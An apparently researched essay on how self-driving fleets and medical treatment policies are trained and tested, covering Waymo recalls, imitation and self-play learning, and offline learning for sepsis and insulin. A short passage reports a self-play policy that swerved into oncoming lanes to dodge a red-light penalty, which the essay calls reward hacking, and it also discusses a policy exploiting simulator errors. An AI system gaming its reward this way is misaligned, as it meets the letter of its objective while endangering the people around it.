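On 22 September, a car slowed to 5 miles per hour for a school bus, then continued before the stop arm had retracted. Waymo's monitoring detected the event, but engineers only later recognised it as the first of its kind. In October they investigated a rise in such events, traced it to the new predictions and wrote a correction. On 30 October an internal safety committee decided to release the correction outside the normal schedule. Waymo validated the correction, then installed it in stages between 5 and 17 November. The company decided on a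 recall on 2 December and filed it eight days later, for 3,067 vehicles. It knew of 12 traffic citations linked to the fault, dated from 25 September to 14 November, and no collisions.

Because Waymo kept version records, it could trace the fault to one release and look for the cause among the changes in that release. It could also identify the affected cars and confirm that every car had received the correction. If each car had learned separately, some might have had the fault and others not. Engineers might also have been unable to reproduce an event from September, because the policy that caused it would have changed by October.

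A fast-learning fleet could also preserve the evidence by saving a copy of its policy at every update, but engineers looking for the cause of a problem would then have to search the differences among many more versions. Waymo took 44 days to start its repair after the first known event. A fleet that updated every five hours would produce more than 200 versions in that time.

### More passed buses after the fix

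Waymo said that the November update had made its cars better than human drivers around school buses, and it refused a request from Texas authorities to suspend service in school districts, according to Axios's *Waymo agrees to software recall to fix illegal school bus passing* (2025). In November 2026, NHTSA opened an inquiry into 2,895 Waymo vehicles to determine whether the fix was adequate. Most of the incidents the agency had identified happened after Waymo finished installing it, according to Claims Journal's *US Opens Probe into Waymo Vehicles Over School Bus Safety Violations* (2026). Waymo responded that it had received no school-bus citations since March, according to St-Pierre's *La NHTSA ouvre une nouvelle enquête sur Waymo pour des infractions* (2026).

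The National Transportation Safety Board (NTSB), which investigates accidents but does not regulate, published preliminary findings on one of these events in *Automated Driving System-Equipped Vehicle Passed School Bus Loading Student Passengers* (2026). On the morning of 12 January 2026, in Austin, Texas, an empty Waymo car was the first vehicle to stop for a school bus picking up children. The car sent a remote assistant in Michigan the question "is this a school bus with active signals?" The assistant answered "No", and the car drove past the extended stop arms. Five other vehicles also passed the bus, and there was no crash.

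In this case the car had stopped and sent a request for help, and a person gave the wrong answer. That looks like a different failure from the one Waymo described in its recall, although the NTSB has not yet determined a probable cause. The board is investigating similar incidents in Austin, including one on 25 March that it added later, according to Talk1370's *NTSB investigating another event involving Waymo vehicle illegally passing Austin school bus*.

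Philip Koopman, an automated-vehicle safety engineer, asked in *NTSB Investigates Waymo School Bus Incidents* whether the behaviour was new or had been there without Waymo noticing. Waymo's recall filing attributed it to the August release. The later incidents make that explanation look incomplete, because either the correction did not fully work or the cars had other ways of making the same mistake. Since Waymo knows which software each car was running, investigators can at least separate the incidents before the update from those after it.

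The bound also applies to repairs. If the corrected cars had passed 300 school buses without a violation, that record would have shown only that they fail less than about once in 100 encounters. A company needs many encounters with the repaired version before it can claim that the repair has worked, and Waymo made its claim within three weeks of finishing the installation.

### Floods and closed lanes

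The school-bus case also counts against gated updates, because Waymo's August release went through whatever tests the company required and still introduced a dangerous fault across the fleet. Two recalls in 2026 point to a further problem, that even a fixed policy can fail in conditions it handles badly.

On 20 April 2026, an empty Waymo car came to a flooded stretch of a road with a 40 mph speed limit. It detected water that might be too deep to cross, slowed down and drove in. The recall that followed, NHTSA's *Part 573 Safety Recall Report 26E026* (2026), covered 3,791 vehicles and software going back to March 2022. No recent update had caused the fault, which had apparently persisted through four years of releases because a clean record is little evidence of safety in conditions that the cars have hardly ever met. Test evidence therefore belongs to one version in one operating domain,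 the stated conditions under which a system may run. Waymo's first remedy, begun on the day of the event, was to shrink that domain by using weather controls and map changes to keep cars away from faster roads at times and places with a raised risk of flooding.

Waymo's cars had more difficulty with construction zones. On 11 and 19 April, six cars drove past ramp-closure signs into planned freeway works in Phoenix. On 18 May, seven more entered closed lanes in the San Francisco Bay Area by driving between the cones. The cars had failed to recognise the zones or had given more weight to avoiding other hazards, according to NHTSA's *Part 573 Safety Recall Report 26E035* (2026), which covered 3,871 vehicles. Waymo restricted freeway driving, updated its software between 16 and 29 June, and began returning to freeways on 25 June.

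Rivers's *Waymo Issues Two Important Safety Recalls On The Same Day* (2026) reports that Waymo's cars were involved in 11 more closed-lane incidents between 1 October and 9 November. Waymo reported no collisions or injuries from the closed-lane incidents. California barred the cars from its freeways, and Waymo then stopped freeway trips nationwide. It issued another recall, for 4,488 vehicles, before it had finished a remedy. A separate recall filed with it concerned officers who direct traffic by hand. In one case, a car followed an officer's directions, lost sight of the officer and had a collision, according to Claims Journal's *Waymo Recalls Self-Driving Cars Over Closed Freeway Lanes, Manual Traffic Control* (2026). Waymo had completed an update for that problem on 6 November.

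These cases show that freezing a policy does not make it safe. They also show that testing before release can miss common situations, such as school buses and roadworks, as well as rare ones. Because the version was fixed, Waymo had a stable system to investigate and, in the flood case, could reduce the risk within a day without changing the policy.

Whether live learning would have done better depends on the reward. The school-bus fault caused no collisions, and driving on saved the passenger time. A car rewarded for quick, crash-free trips would have scored slightly higher by passing the bus, so it would have learned to do so more often. To discourage this, the designers would have had to include stop arms in the reward, so they would have had to anticipate the problem their tests had missed.

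Faster learning would help more with closed lanes, because road crews set out cones differently each night. If seven cars make the same mistake in a day, learning from the first mistake might prevent the other six. A company can get some of that benefit by keeping its cars off that stretch of road as soon as one reports trouble. Changing the policy itself overnight might teach the cars to handle the cones, but the company would then have to retest whether they still stop for school buses.

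## Imitation and simulated practice in self-driving cars

Developers can do most of the training before release, which avoids both exploration on public roads and a new round of testing every night. The most plentiful training data is recorded human driving. *Scaling Self-Play for End-to-End Driving* (Rowe, Girgis et al., 2026) reports that behaviour cloning, the simplest form of imitation learning, is still the dominant way to train "end-to-end" policies, which turn sensor readings directly into a planned path. Developers add reinforcement learning in simulators, mainly to correct the weaknesses of cloning.

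### How small errors compound

A cloned policy learns only from situations that competent drivers got into. If it steers slightly wide on a bend, the car may end up half a metre closer to the kerb than any car in the log. The policy has no example of how to recover from there, so its next action is more likely to be wrong too, and the car may drift further.

Ross and Bagnell (2010), in *Efficient Reductions for Imitation Learning*, worked out how bad this can get. Let T be the number of decisions in a drive and ε the policy's average error rate in situations the expert visits. If one error did not lead to another, the policy would make εT mistakes on average. Ross and Bagnell showed that the cost can instead grow with εT². For an error rate of one in 1,000 and 100 decisions, which is ten seconds of driving at ten decisions a second:

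εT = 0.001 × 100 = 0.1

εT² = 0.001 × 100² = 10

An average error rate of 0.001 over 100 decisions could mean a 10% chance of error on the first decision and none on the rest. If that first error takes the car somewhere the policy can't handle, all 100 decisions go wrong, for an average of 10 errors per drive. If the risk of a first error is the same at every decision, the average is about five. If errors didn't lead to more errors, it would be 0.1. Doubling the length of the drive at the same error rate raises the average from 0.1 to 0.2 in this last case, but from 10 to 40 in the first.

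Cars can usually recover from a small drift, so this is a worst case. Ross, Gordon and Bagnell (2010), in *A Reduction of Imitation Learning and Structured Prediction to No-Regret Online Learning*, proved that if the expert could correct any single error at a cost of at most u, the extra cost is at most uεT. But ε must then be the error rate in situations the policy itself reaches. Their method, DAgger, collects the data for this. The policy drives, an expert labels each situation it reaches with the right action, and the policy trains again on the enlarged dataset. In a real car, this would mean letting a half-trained policy steer.

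Foster, Block and Misra (2024) later proved, in *Is Behavior Cloning All You Need?*, that cloning's error can be kept to linear growth without any new driving data. The proof requires training with the logarithmic loss, a single policy used at every step, and an expert who always does the same thing in the same situation. Human drivers vary in what they do, and with variable experts quadratic growth can be unavoidable. Rowe and colleagues call the faults of cloning intrinsic. That seems too strong for compounding errors, but it is fairer for gaps in coverage, since a log contains few near-crashes and cloning gives the policy no explicit signal that a crash is worse than a clumsy lane change.

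### Adding a reward to human examples

In a simulator, a policy can drift towards the kerb, hit it and learn from the result. Engineers call this closed-loop training because each action changes the next situation. Cloning is open-loop because it compares the policy's choices with the log without simulating their consequences.

Waymo researchers Lu, Fu and colleagues (2022) combined imitation with closed-loop reinforcement learning in *Imitation Is Not Enough*. They trained a policy to maximise a reward plus a weighted score for matching human drivers. The reward covered only the distance to other road users and to the edge of the road. The policy learned everything else, such as a natural speed through a junction, from the human examples.

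The data came from more than 100,000 miles of driving in San Francisco, cut into ten-second segments. To find hard segments, the team trained a classifier to predict which ones would end in a collision or near miss if an internal Waymo planner drove them again. The table shows the results for policies trained on the hardest 10% of segments. A failure is a collision or a departure from the road.

| Training method | Failures, hardest 1% of segments | Failures, all segments | Distance covered, relative to the human driver |
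|---|---|---|---|
| Behaviour cloning | 5.79% | 3.64% | 98% |
| Closed-loop imitation | 4.21% | 2.45% | 97% |
| Reinforcement learning alone | 4.33% | 5.60% | 71% |
| Imitation plus reinforcement learning | 2.59% | 2.81% | 88% |

On the hardest segments, the combined policy failed 38% less often than closed-loop imitation. Across all segments, it did no better and covered less distance. Some of its advantage may come from more cautious driving, although the policy trained by reinforcement learning alone was even more cautious and failed more often. Lu and colleagues found that a small extra reward for progress restored much of the lost distance with little reduction in safety.

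The simulated traffic was a weakness because other vehicles replayed their recorded movements whatever the test car did. If the test car slowed where the human driver had not, the car behind could run into it, even though a real driver might have braked. Such collisions accounted for 15 of 40 sampled failures of the combined policy, compared with six of 40 for closed-loop imitation.

### Practising among copies of itself

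In self-play, the policy drives every car in the simulation, so the traffic reacts. Cusumano-Towner, Hafner and colleagues (2025), in *Robust Autonomy Emerges from Self-Play*, used this method at Apple to train a policy without human driving data. One network controlled up to 150 cars, lorries, cyclists and pedestrians in each simulated world. Its reward combined reaching a destination with penalties for collisions, running red lights and harsh manoeuvres. The weights varied between road users, so some drove cautiously, others were likely to run red lights, and a few would drive against the traffic.

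Training covered 1.6 billion kilometres, or about 9,500 years of driving, in under ten days on one eight-processor machine. In one exercise, where an obstruction forced several motorway lanes into one, the cars merged reliably only after about 90 million kilometres of practice. Simulating that distance cost less than $450.

The finished policy beat the best specialised policies on three public benchmarks. In a longer simulated test, it averaged more than 3 million kilometres, or 17.5 years of continuous driving, between incidents. But every other road user in that test ran the same policy with settings that favoured safety, and the team had reduced the random disturbances, so the figure is weak evidence about the policy's crash rate among human drivers. The policy also received the positions and speeds of nearby vehicles directly instead of detecting them in camera images. Cusumano-Towner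 and colleagues acknowledge that they must transfer such policies to real vehicles before making claims about the physical world.

Sisask, Tampuu and Matiisen (2026) tried to repeat the result in *What Emerges and What Breaks in Self-Play Driving*. They trained similar policies on a map of Tartu, the Estonian city where they hope to run them on a real car. On one set of routes in the CARLA simulator, their policies scored 29 and 30 out of 100, against 93 for Apple's. The Tartu policies were about a tenth of the size and had far less practice, which may explain part of the gap.

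The team also inspected 110 red-light violations. In about 16% of them, the car had swerved into the oncoming lane. The training simulator represented a red light as a line across the car's own lane and penalised the car for touching it, so swerving around the line avoided the penalty. This is reward hacking, and on a real street it could cause a head-on collision. Apple's policy rarely ran red lights, although its simulator apparently modelled them in much the same way, so this kind of model does not always lead to the behaviour.

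The other 84% came from a difference between the simulators' rules. CARLA counts a violation if the light turns red before the car has fully entered the junction, even if the car has already crossed the stop line. The training simulator allowed cars to continue in that case.

Even a policy that avoids crashes may drive in ways that other people can't predict. *SPACeR* (2025) treats this divergence from human behaviour as a main obstacle to using self-play on real roads. PlusAI (2026), a developer of self-driving lorries, is more optimistic. It reports that cooperative habits, such as yielding to a merging vehicle, emerge from self-play without instruction.

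A little human data seems to help when simulated practice is limited. In *Human-like autonomy emerges from self-play and a pinch of human data* (2026), a policy trained on 100 maps had an at-fault collision rate of 28.9% in traffic that followed a standard driving model. Adding 30 minutes of human driving cut the rate to 16.8%, while adding three hours cut it only to 21.8%. Training on 10,000 maps with no human driving lowered it to 3.2%.

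### Waymo's two learning loops

Waymo's *Demonstrably Safe AI For Autonomous Driving*, published in December 2025, describes how the company combines these methods in a service with paying passengers. Three systems share one underlying model. The Driver chooses the car's path, the Simulator generates traffic and sensor readings, and the Critic evaluates the driving. Each starts as a large "teacher" model that is too slow for routine use, so engineers train a smaller "student" to imitate it. The student version of the Driver runs in the car.

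The inner loop is reinforcement learning in scenes from the Simulator. All the trial and error happens there, where a bad left turn wastes only some computing time.

The outer loop starts with events on the road. Suppose a driverless car stops with its front end over a pedestrian crossing. The Critic searches the fleet's logs and flags the event. Waymo generates a better version of the behaviour, such as stopping two metres earlier, and adds it to the Driver's training data. The revised Driver goes back into the Simulator, and the Critic checks whether the fix worked. Waymo releases the revised Driver only once its safety framework "confirms the absence of unreasonable risk".

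The released Driver only proposes trajectories, meaning the path and speeds for the next few seconds. A separate validation layer in the car checks each one. This runtime monitor can guard against some errors that the tests missed.

The outer loop already provides much of what advocates of live learning want, since the policy improves from the results of its own driving. Waymo says that its driverless mileage now far exceeds its manually driven mileage and that no amount of simulation can replace it. The release decision makes the process a gated update, and that decision is only as good as the tests behind it, as the school-bus recall showed.

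The safeguards are also not fully independent, because the Driver, the Simulator and the Critic share a model. Waymo presents this as a strength, since an improvement to the model benefits all three systems. But if the model has learned to overlook a kind of hazard, the Driver may not respond to it, the Simulator may rarely produce it and the Critic may fail to flag it. The onboard check also uses signals from the shared model.

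### Nvidia, Tesla and Wayve

The chipmaker Nvidia offers similar tools to other developers. Its Alpamayo platform includes open driving models, a simulator called AlpaSim, and AlpaGym, which connects the two for reinforcement learning. Training begins with a model that has already learned from recorded driving. In Nvidia's suggested sample reward, each unit of progress adds 1 point, a collision subtracts 10 and leaving the road subtracts 5. A small penalty grows with the car's distance from the recorded path, so training still includes some imitation.

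Unlike the replayed traffic in Waymo's 2022 study, AlpaGym's simulated road users can react to the car. NVIDIA's *Taking Alpamayo to New Heights with Driving Foundation Models and Closed-Loop Training* also introduced Alpamayo 2 Super, a 32-billion-parameter model that had undergone reinforcement learning. The company suggests using it as an offline teacher for smaller models that run in cars, an arrangement Waymo also uses. AlpaGym's procedure ends when the developer exports a fixed version of the model and tests it on scenes kept out of training. The carmaker is left to collect fleet data and decide whether to release the model.

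Tesla's methods are known mostly from talks and second-hand accounts. Ashok Elluswamy, its vice president of AI, gave a technical overview at a computer vision conference in October 2025, according to *A Peek into Tesla's Autonomous Future* (2025). Merritt's summary of one of his presentations describes a neural network that generates video for all eight of a car's cameras. Tesla uses it for testing, training and reinforcement learning, and can replay an old failure to see whether a new model handles it. If the summary is accurate, Tesla also does its trial and error before release.

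In 2018, Wayve let a real car learn by trial and error on a private road. It now emphasises end-to-end learning and world models, which are networks that predict how a scene will develop. Its chief executive, Alex Kendall, explains the approach in Sequoia Capital's *How End-to-End Learning Created Autonomous Driving 2.0*. In March 2025 the company launched GAIA-2, which generates synthetic driving video, as James reports in *Wayve launches GAIA-2 video-generative world model for synthetic data generation* (2025). This shows that Wayve has moved much of its effort into simulation, but not how much of its training is reinforcement learning and how much is imitation.

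### How faithful the simulator has to be

All of this depends on simulated practice carrying over to the road. Reinforcement learning makes that harder because it trains a policy to do whatever earns reward, even when the reward comes from an error in the simulator.

Suppose a simulator gives a wet road a friction coefficient of 0.7 when the real value is 0.5. At 50 km/h, a car braking as hard as its tyres allow needs about 14 metres to stop in the simulator and 20 metres on the road. A policy rewarded for progress may learn to start braking 14 metres before an obstacle, because that always works in the simulator. A policy that copies careful drivers would probably brake earlier and never learn to exploit the error. The Tartu team had a similar problem when its simulated cars took sharp bends at physically impossible speeds, and fixed it by adding a limit on friction.

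The usual defence is to vary the simulator randomly during training, as Mestres and colleagues did for their humanoid robot. Sisask and colleagues randomly changed how strongly each car responded to steering and acceleration, without giving the policy those values. Policies trained without this variation made no meaningful progress when moved to CARLA. However, this test only moved policies from one simulator to another, and randomisation helps only with differences that developers thought to vary.

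Camera images add another gap. Realistic video takes a lot of computation to generate, so Rowe and colleagues first trained a teacher by reinforcement learning on simple lists of positions and speeds. They then trained a student to match the teacher from views of a crude world made of boxes, using a self-play version of DAgger in which the teacher replaced the human expert. Finally, they retrained only the part of the student that interprets images, using matched pairs of real and simulated views.

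In HUGSIM, a photorealistic simulator, the student averaged 38.5, against 35.7 for the same design trained on human driving. That is encouraging for a policy that never copied a human path. But on the most extreme scenes, where developers most need simulated practice, the student scored 21.6 and the human-trained version scored 32.5.

Some policies trained in simulation have already driven on real roads. *Learning to Drive from a World Model* (2025) trained one in a simulator built from real driving data and evaluated it in a driver-assistance system. A person supervises the car in such a system, so the test is less demanding than driverless service.

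In February 2026, Waymo introduced the Waymo World Model, a simulator built on Google DeepMind's Genie 3. It produces matching camera images and lidar readings (distances measured by laser). Engineers can change the weather with a written instruction, or simulate what would have happened if the car had gone ahead instead of yielding. Because Genie 3 learned from a very large collection of videos covering far more than driving, the simulator can also produce events that Waymo's fleet has never recorded, such as a tornado or an elephant in the road.

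Simulations of those events are also the hardest to check. Waymo can compare a simulated left turn with thousands of real ones, but none of its cars has a recorded encounter with a tornado. In Axios' *Robotaxis are learning to drive in an AI-simulated world*, Philip Koopman asked, "Where's the ground truth?" Missy Cummings, a robotics professor and former adviser to NHTSA, told Axios it was "the ultimate in hubris" to use simulated data both to build and to validate world models.

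Waymo responded by citing its own research, which found that its cars had a tenth as many crashes with serious injuries as human drivers over 127 million miles. This is good evidence that the whole process works in the conditions the cars usually meet, but it doesn't show how much the simulator contributed. In February, Waymo published a simulated scene of a flooded cul-de-sac, and two months later one of its cars drove into a flooded road. Simulating floods helps only if engineers include them in training and reward the car for turning back.

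Waabi, another developer, told Axios that its simulator had a "realism score" of 99.7%, based on paired tests of how the same system drives in simulation and in the real world. Paired tests answer Koopman's question more directly because they compare the simulator with real driving, but they cover only situations that a company can stage or record. A high overall score could also hide poor agreement in the few situations that matter most.

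### Reinforcement learning before release

The self-driving industry now uses reinforcement learning. Waymo trains its Driver with it, Nvidia distributes tools for it, PlusAI reports using it, and Tesla appears to use it. These companies do the trial and error in simulation, and the version they put on the road does not learn as it drives.

Reinforcement learning was scarce in earlier self-driving work partly because the tools were lacking. In *V-Max*, Charraut, Tournaire and colleagues (2025) at the car-parts maker Valeo blame the lack of fast, standard simulators. Entrants in nuPlan, a 2023 driving competition, had no suitable environment for reinforcement learning, and the organisers concluded that learned policies could not compete with simple hand-written rules. After the Valeo team built the missing tools, its best policy completed 97.4% of the scenarios in a Waymo dataset. Each scenario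 lasts nine seconds, so a policy that fails one in 38 is far from roadworthy, but the result shows that the earlier finding reflected the tools as much as the method. The lack of reinforcement learning in those years should therefore not be taken as a considered judgement that the method was dangerous.

The absence of live learning is better evidence of caution, because Waymo has the data for it and still puts every change through a release decision. But safety may not be the only reason. Waymo's teacher models are too large to run in a car, and the smaller onboard model learns by copying them. A car that learned on board from its own driving would have to do so without the teacher, the Simulator or the Critic, so Waymo would have practical reasons to train in a data centre even if live learning were safe.

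## Learning from patient records and from trials in medicine

For most diseases, medicine has no equivalent of Waymo's Simulator, because nobody can reliably model how a 70-year-old with pneumonia and weak kidneys, for example, will respond to the next dose of a drug. Hospitals do have detailed records of how doctors treated thousands of earlier patients and which of them survived. Researchers who want to learn a treatment policy have therefore relied mainly on offline reinforcement learning, which uses those records without treating any patients.

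A policy trained only on patient records cannot try treatments that are missing from them. *Challenges for Reinforcement Learning in Healthcare* (2021) points out that medical records cover only some of the possible combinations of patient and treatment. Blood sugar control is a partial exception because researchers have built simulated patients for it. *On the road to fully automated insulin delivery*, a 2026 review, describes an insulin controller that used reinforcement learning and was run on simulated patients without being told when they ate.

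Much of the argument about offline learning concerns sepsis, a reaction to infection that damages the patient's own organs. Doctors in intensive care support the patient's blood pressure with intravenous fluids and with vasopressors, drugs that narrow the blood vessels, but they disagree about how much of each to give and when. In the usual set-up, the policy chooses one of five levels of fluid and one of five levels of vasopressor every four hours, 25 combinations in all. It receives a reward only at the end, +100 if the patient survives and −100 if not.

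### Scoring a policy on other people's decisions

Once researchers have trained such a policy, they need to know whether it is any good before a patient receives it. Off-policy evaluation estimates how well one policy would do from data produced by another, in this case the doctors. The most common method is importance sampling, which Gottesman, Johansson and colleagues (2018), in *Evaluating Reinforcement Learning Algorithms in Observational Health Settings*, set out for sepsis:

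V = (1/N) Σₙ wₙRₙ

wₙ = ∏ₜ π_new(aₜ | sₜ) / π_doc(aₜ | sₜ)

V is the estimated value of the new policy, N is the number of patients and Rₙ is the outcome for patient n. The weight wₙ is the product of one ratio for each step t. Each ratio is the probability that the new policy would choose the treatment the patient received, a, in the patient's condition at the time, s, divided by the probability that doctors would choose it.

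Suppose doctors give a drug to one in four patients in a certain condition, and the new policy would always give it. Each patient who got the drug has a weight of 1 ÷ 0.25 = 4, and so also represents three similar patients who did not get it and have a weight of zero. For a single decision, this gives an accurate estimate if there are enough patients.

The more decisions a treatment policy involves, the fewer patient records match it throughout. If doctors match the proposed treatment half the time at each of ten steps, the chance that a record matches at every step is (1/2)¹⁰, or one in 1,024. A hospital with 20,000 patients would have about 20 matching records, each given a weight of 1,024. If the true death rate under the new policy were 20%, there could easily be anywhere from one to eight deaths among those 20 patients, giving an estimated death rate between 5% and 40%.

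Much the same happens with real data. Gottesman and colleagues trained a sepsis policy and tried to evaluate it on 3,855 patients. On average, only 25 patients had a weight above zero. Their stays were also unusually short, averaging 3.7 four-hour intervals against 13 for the whole group, because a shorter stay has fewer decisions on which the doctors could differ from the policy. Even a policy that always chose the doctors' most common treatment matched the records of only 167 patients.

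With so few patients, the plain formula gave values many orders of magnitude outside the possible range of −100 to +100. Dividing by the sum of the weights instead of by N makes the estimates more stable but adds some bias. When Gottesman and colleagues used an estimator of this kind, the best-scoring policy was never to treat anyone. The only records that matched it belonged to patients who had needed neither fluids nor vasopressors, most of whom were going to live anyway.

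### Missing causes and rare treatments

A larger hospital database would help with small numbers but not with hidden confounding, which arises when something missing from the records influenced both the treatment and the outcome. In this invented example, a drug lowers the death rate among severely ill patients and among mildly ill ones:

| Patients | Treated | Deaths | Untreated | Deaths |
|---|---|---|---|---|
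| Severely ill | 80 | 32 (40%) | 20 | 10 (50%) |
| Mildly ill | 20 | 1 (5%) | 80 | 8 (10%) |
| All | 100 | 33 (33%) | 100 | 18 (18%) |

Doctors gave the drug mostly to severely ill patients, so treated patients died nearly twice as often overall. If the records include how ill each patient was, an algorithm can compare treated and untreated patients of similar severity. If doctors judged severity from the look of the patient's skin and nobody wrote it down, the algorithm has only the overall death rates in the bottom row and learns to withhold a useful drug. Ten times as many records would lead to the same mistake with greater statistical confidence. No statistical test can confirm that the records contain every factor that affected both treatment and survival, so Gottesman and colleagues advise researchers to ask clinicians what is missing.

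They saw a related error in their own policies, which tended to recommend minimal treatment for the sickest patients. Almost all of those patients had received aggressive treatment, and many had died. Because the data had hardly any examples of minimal treatment, the algorithm rated it as possibly better than aggressive treatment, which had a bad record.

Offline methods usually guard against this by penalising treatments that are rare in the data. One way is to subtract from each treatment's average reward an amount that shrinks as examples accumulate, such as 100/√n for a treatment given n times. A treatment given to 10,000 patients with an average reward of 60 then scores 59. A second treatment, given to four patients who all survived, has an average of 100 but scores only 50, so the policy chooses the first. If 25 patients had received the second treatment and all survived, it would score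 80 and the policy would choose it instead. A cruder method bars the policy from choosing any treatment given fewer than some minimum number of times.

The penalty addresses a lack of data but not confounding, which can be as severe for common treatments as for rare ones. It also keeps the policy close to existing practice. Gottesman and colleagues accept this as the proper limit of the method: researchers can use old records to identify which of the decisions doctors already make turned out best, but not to discover a treatment that nobody has tried, however good it might be.

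### The AI Clinician

The best-known attempt, *The Artificial Intelligence Clinician learns optimal treatment strategies for sepsis*, came out later in 2018. Komorowski, Celi and colleagues used 17,083 intensive care admissions from Boston to develop a policy they called the AI Clinician. They sorted patients' conditions into 750 groups, learned the best of 25 combinations of fluid and vasopressor doses for each group, and tested the policy on 79,073 admissions elsewhere in the United States. On a scale from −100 to +100, they estimated the policy's value at 84.5 and the doctors' at 56.9. The policy recommended less fluid and more vasopressor than doctors gave. Death rates were lowest among patients whose actual doses matched its recommendations.

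That last finding is weaker support than it seems, because Gottesman and colleagues had already shown how easily it can arise by accident. Using the same Boston database, they plotted death rates against the gap between the dose a patient received and the dose their own policy recommended. Death rates were lowest where the gap was zero. The plots had the same shape for a policy that picked doses at random and for one that never treated anyone. Sicker patients receive larger doses and die more often, so patients whose doses are far above a low recommendation do worse whether or not the recommendation is good. Three of the AI Clinician's developers, Komorowski, Celi and Faisal, co-wrote that paper.

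Jeter, Josef and colleagues (2019) criticized the system in *Does the “Artificial Intelligence Clinician” learn optimal treatment strategies for sepsis*. They noticed that in most of the 500 versions the developers had built, a policy of giving no drugs scored higher than the doctors, which suggested a fault in the scoring. The scoring used importance sampling, which gives almost no weight to a patient whom the policy would have treated differently. The doctors' score therefore includes patients who died despite good care, while a policy's score mostly leaves out such patients if the policy would have treated them differently.

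They also objected to the four-hour intervals. Within one interval, a patient's blood pressure can collapse, a doctor can start a vasopressor, and the pressure can recover. The record may then show a patient with normal average pressure who received the drug, and the algorithm may learn to give vasopressors to people who don't need them. When Jeter and colleagues built their own version with one-hour intervals, it recommended no treatment for one patient through hours of dangerously low blood pressure.

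Komorowski, Celi and colleagues (2019), in *Understanding the Artificial Intelligence Clinician and optimal treatment strategies for sepsis*, replied that this version used a different model and a much smaller group of patients, all of whom had received both fluids and vasopressors. One patient's chart from it is therefore weak evidence about the AI Clinician. They agreed that the no-drug score reflected only the healthiest patients, but pointed out that their policy gave more vasopressor than doctors did, so it could not have scored well by leaving patients untreated. They had also barred the policy from recommending treatments that doctors rarely chose. In 513 of the 750 groups, more than 5% of doctors had made the recommended choice.

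The reply answers the objection to the chart and the simplest form of the objection to the scoring. It is less convincing on sample size. A treatment that 5% of doctors choose is common enough to learn something about, but almost no patient would receive ten such choices in a row. A policy can therefore differ greatly from "never treat" while its score still depends on a small, unusual group of patients.

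The dispute over intervals has no good solution within the records, because shorter intervals make the policy more sensible but its evaluation weaker. Hourly data capture a collapse in blood pressure that four-hour data miss, but they turn ten decisions into 40. Doctors seldom change their minds every hour, so they would agree with the policy more often at each step. Even at 80% agreement, only about one record in 7,500 would match the policy for all 40 steps.

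Komorowski and colleagues described their system as "nowhere near ready" to recommend doses directly to patients and said it needed prospective testing, meaning tests on new patients. A later study, *Quantifying the impact of AI recommendations with explanations on prescription decision making*, tried the system's advice on 24 patient scenarios, which tested how people use the advice more than whether it saves lives.

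### OVISS and the timing of vasopressin

Kalimouttou, Kennedy and colleagues (2025) studied a narrower question in *Optimal Vasopressin Initiation in Septic Shock*. Patients in septic shock, the most dangerous stage of sepsis, usually receive the vasopressor norepinephrine first. Doctors may then add a second drug, vasopressin, but they have little trial evidence about when to do so. The study, known as OVISS, reduced the 25 choices to an hourly decision about whether to start vasopressin, which made the learning problem far smaller. The reward combined survival with blood pressure, organ function, lactate (a sign of poor circulation) and the norepinephrine dose, so the algorithm received feedback before the final outcome, as Jeter and colleagues had wanted.

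The team trained the rule on 3,608 patients from five California hospitals and evaluated it on 10,217 patients from 227 others. The rule would have started vasopressin in 87% of these patients, while doctors had started it in 31%. It would also have started vasopressin at a lower norepinephrine dose, typically 0.20 micrograms per kilogram per minute instead of 0.37. After adjustment for recorded differences, patients whose treatment agreed with the rule had 19% lower odds of dying in hospital (95% confidence interval 9% to 27%).

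Kalimouttou and colleagues did more than earlier studies to look for hidden confounding. In one check, they tested whether agreement with the rule predicted something it could not have caused, whether a death fell in an odd-numbered or even-numbered time block, and found that it did not. They also calculated that a missing factor could explain the whole benefit if it made agreement with the rule 46% more likely (a ratio of 1.46) and was linked to survival just as strongly. Their records lacked the source of each infection and how soon doctors brought it under control, and either could plausibly matter that much.

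The result also lost statistical significance when the researchers used two-hour intervals, weighted the parts of the reward equally, or made the algorithm value later outcomes slightly less. *ABC'S of AI*, a guide for clinicians that uses OVISS as an example, reports that randomised trials of vasopressin and similar drugs have found a much smaller effect on deaths, a reduction of about 5% that could be due to chance. Those trials mostly tested whether to give the drug, not exactly when, so they don't refute OVISS, but they do make a large benefit from better timing alone harder to believe. Natalie Achamallah, a critical care doctor quoted in CHEST Physician's *Study shows earlier vasopressin initiation for sepsis reduced in-hospital mortality*, said OVISS does not show that reinforcement learning makes these decisions better than clinicians do.

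No randomised trial appears to have tested the OVISS rule yet, although its developers plan to use it in clinical settings, according to HospiMedica's *AI Helps Optimize Therapy Selection and Dosing for Septic Shock*. A trial of a related question, VASSPR, was already under way. *Protocol and Statistical Analysis Plan for the Vasopressin for Septic Shock* describes how hospitals are assigned to start vasopressin either early, at a norepinephrine dose of 0.1, or late, at 0.4. The trial involves 2,050 patients and was due to finish collecting its main results in July 2026, according to BiotechHunter's *Vasopressin for Septic Shock Pragmatic Trial*. If the early group does better, that would support starting vasopressin earlier, as OVISS recommends. But it would not show that the learned rule is worth using, because a doctor can apply a single threshold without an algorithm.

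### Insulin trials

Reinforcement learning for insulin dosing has come closer to routine use, partly because outcomes appear within hours. Offline methods are still mostly evaluated on patient records and by expert review. *A distributional reinforcement learning model for optimal glucose control after cardiac surgery* describes GLUCOSE, a system trained on data from 5,228 patients. Senior clinicians judged its doses comparable to or better than their own, but the study did not use it to treat patients.

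*Real-Time AI-Assisted Insulin Titration System for Glucose Control* (Ying, Fan and colleagues, 2025) reports a randomised trial of another AI dosing system on 149 hospital patients with type 2 diabetes in China. For five days, half received doses suggested by the system and half doses chosen by senior specialists. Blood sugar was within the target range 76.4% of the time in the first group and 73.6% in the second. The difference could be due to chance, but the result met the trial's aim, which was to show that the system was not much worse than the specialists. Nobody in either group had a severe episode of low blood sugar.

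Doctors confirmed every dose and accepted 752 of the system's 760 suggestions. The suggestions may have been good, or the doctors may have stopped checking them carefully, which is also a problem with human approval in other industries. The trial tested a dosing tool under supervision for less than a week, so it provides no evidence about what would happen if such a tool were allowed to experiment.

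Outside hospital, insulin pumps that adjust their own doses mostly rely on a mathematical model of the patient's blood sugar. *Artificial Pancreas and Closed-Loop Insulin Delivery* reports a small trial in which a neural network did about as well as one such model with a sixth of the computation. Blood sugar stayed in the target range 86.1% of the time with the network and 87.5% with the model. According to the review, machine learning is likely to reduce the computation that proven controllers need before it replaces them.

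### Algorithms that learn from their participants

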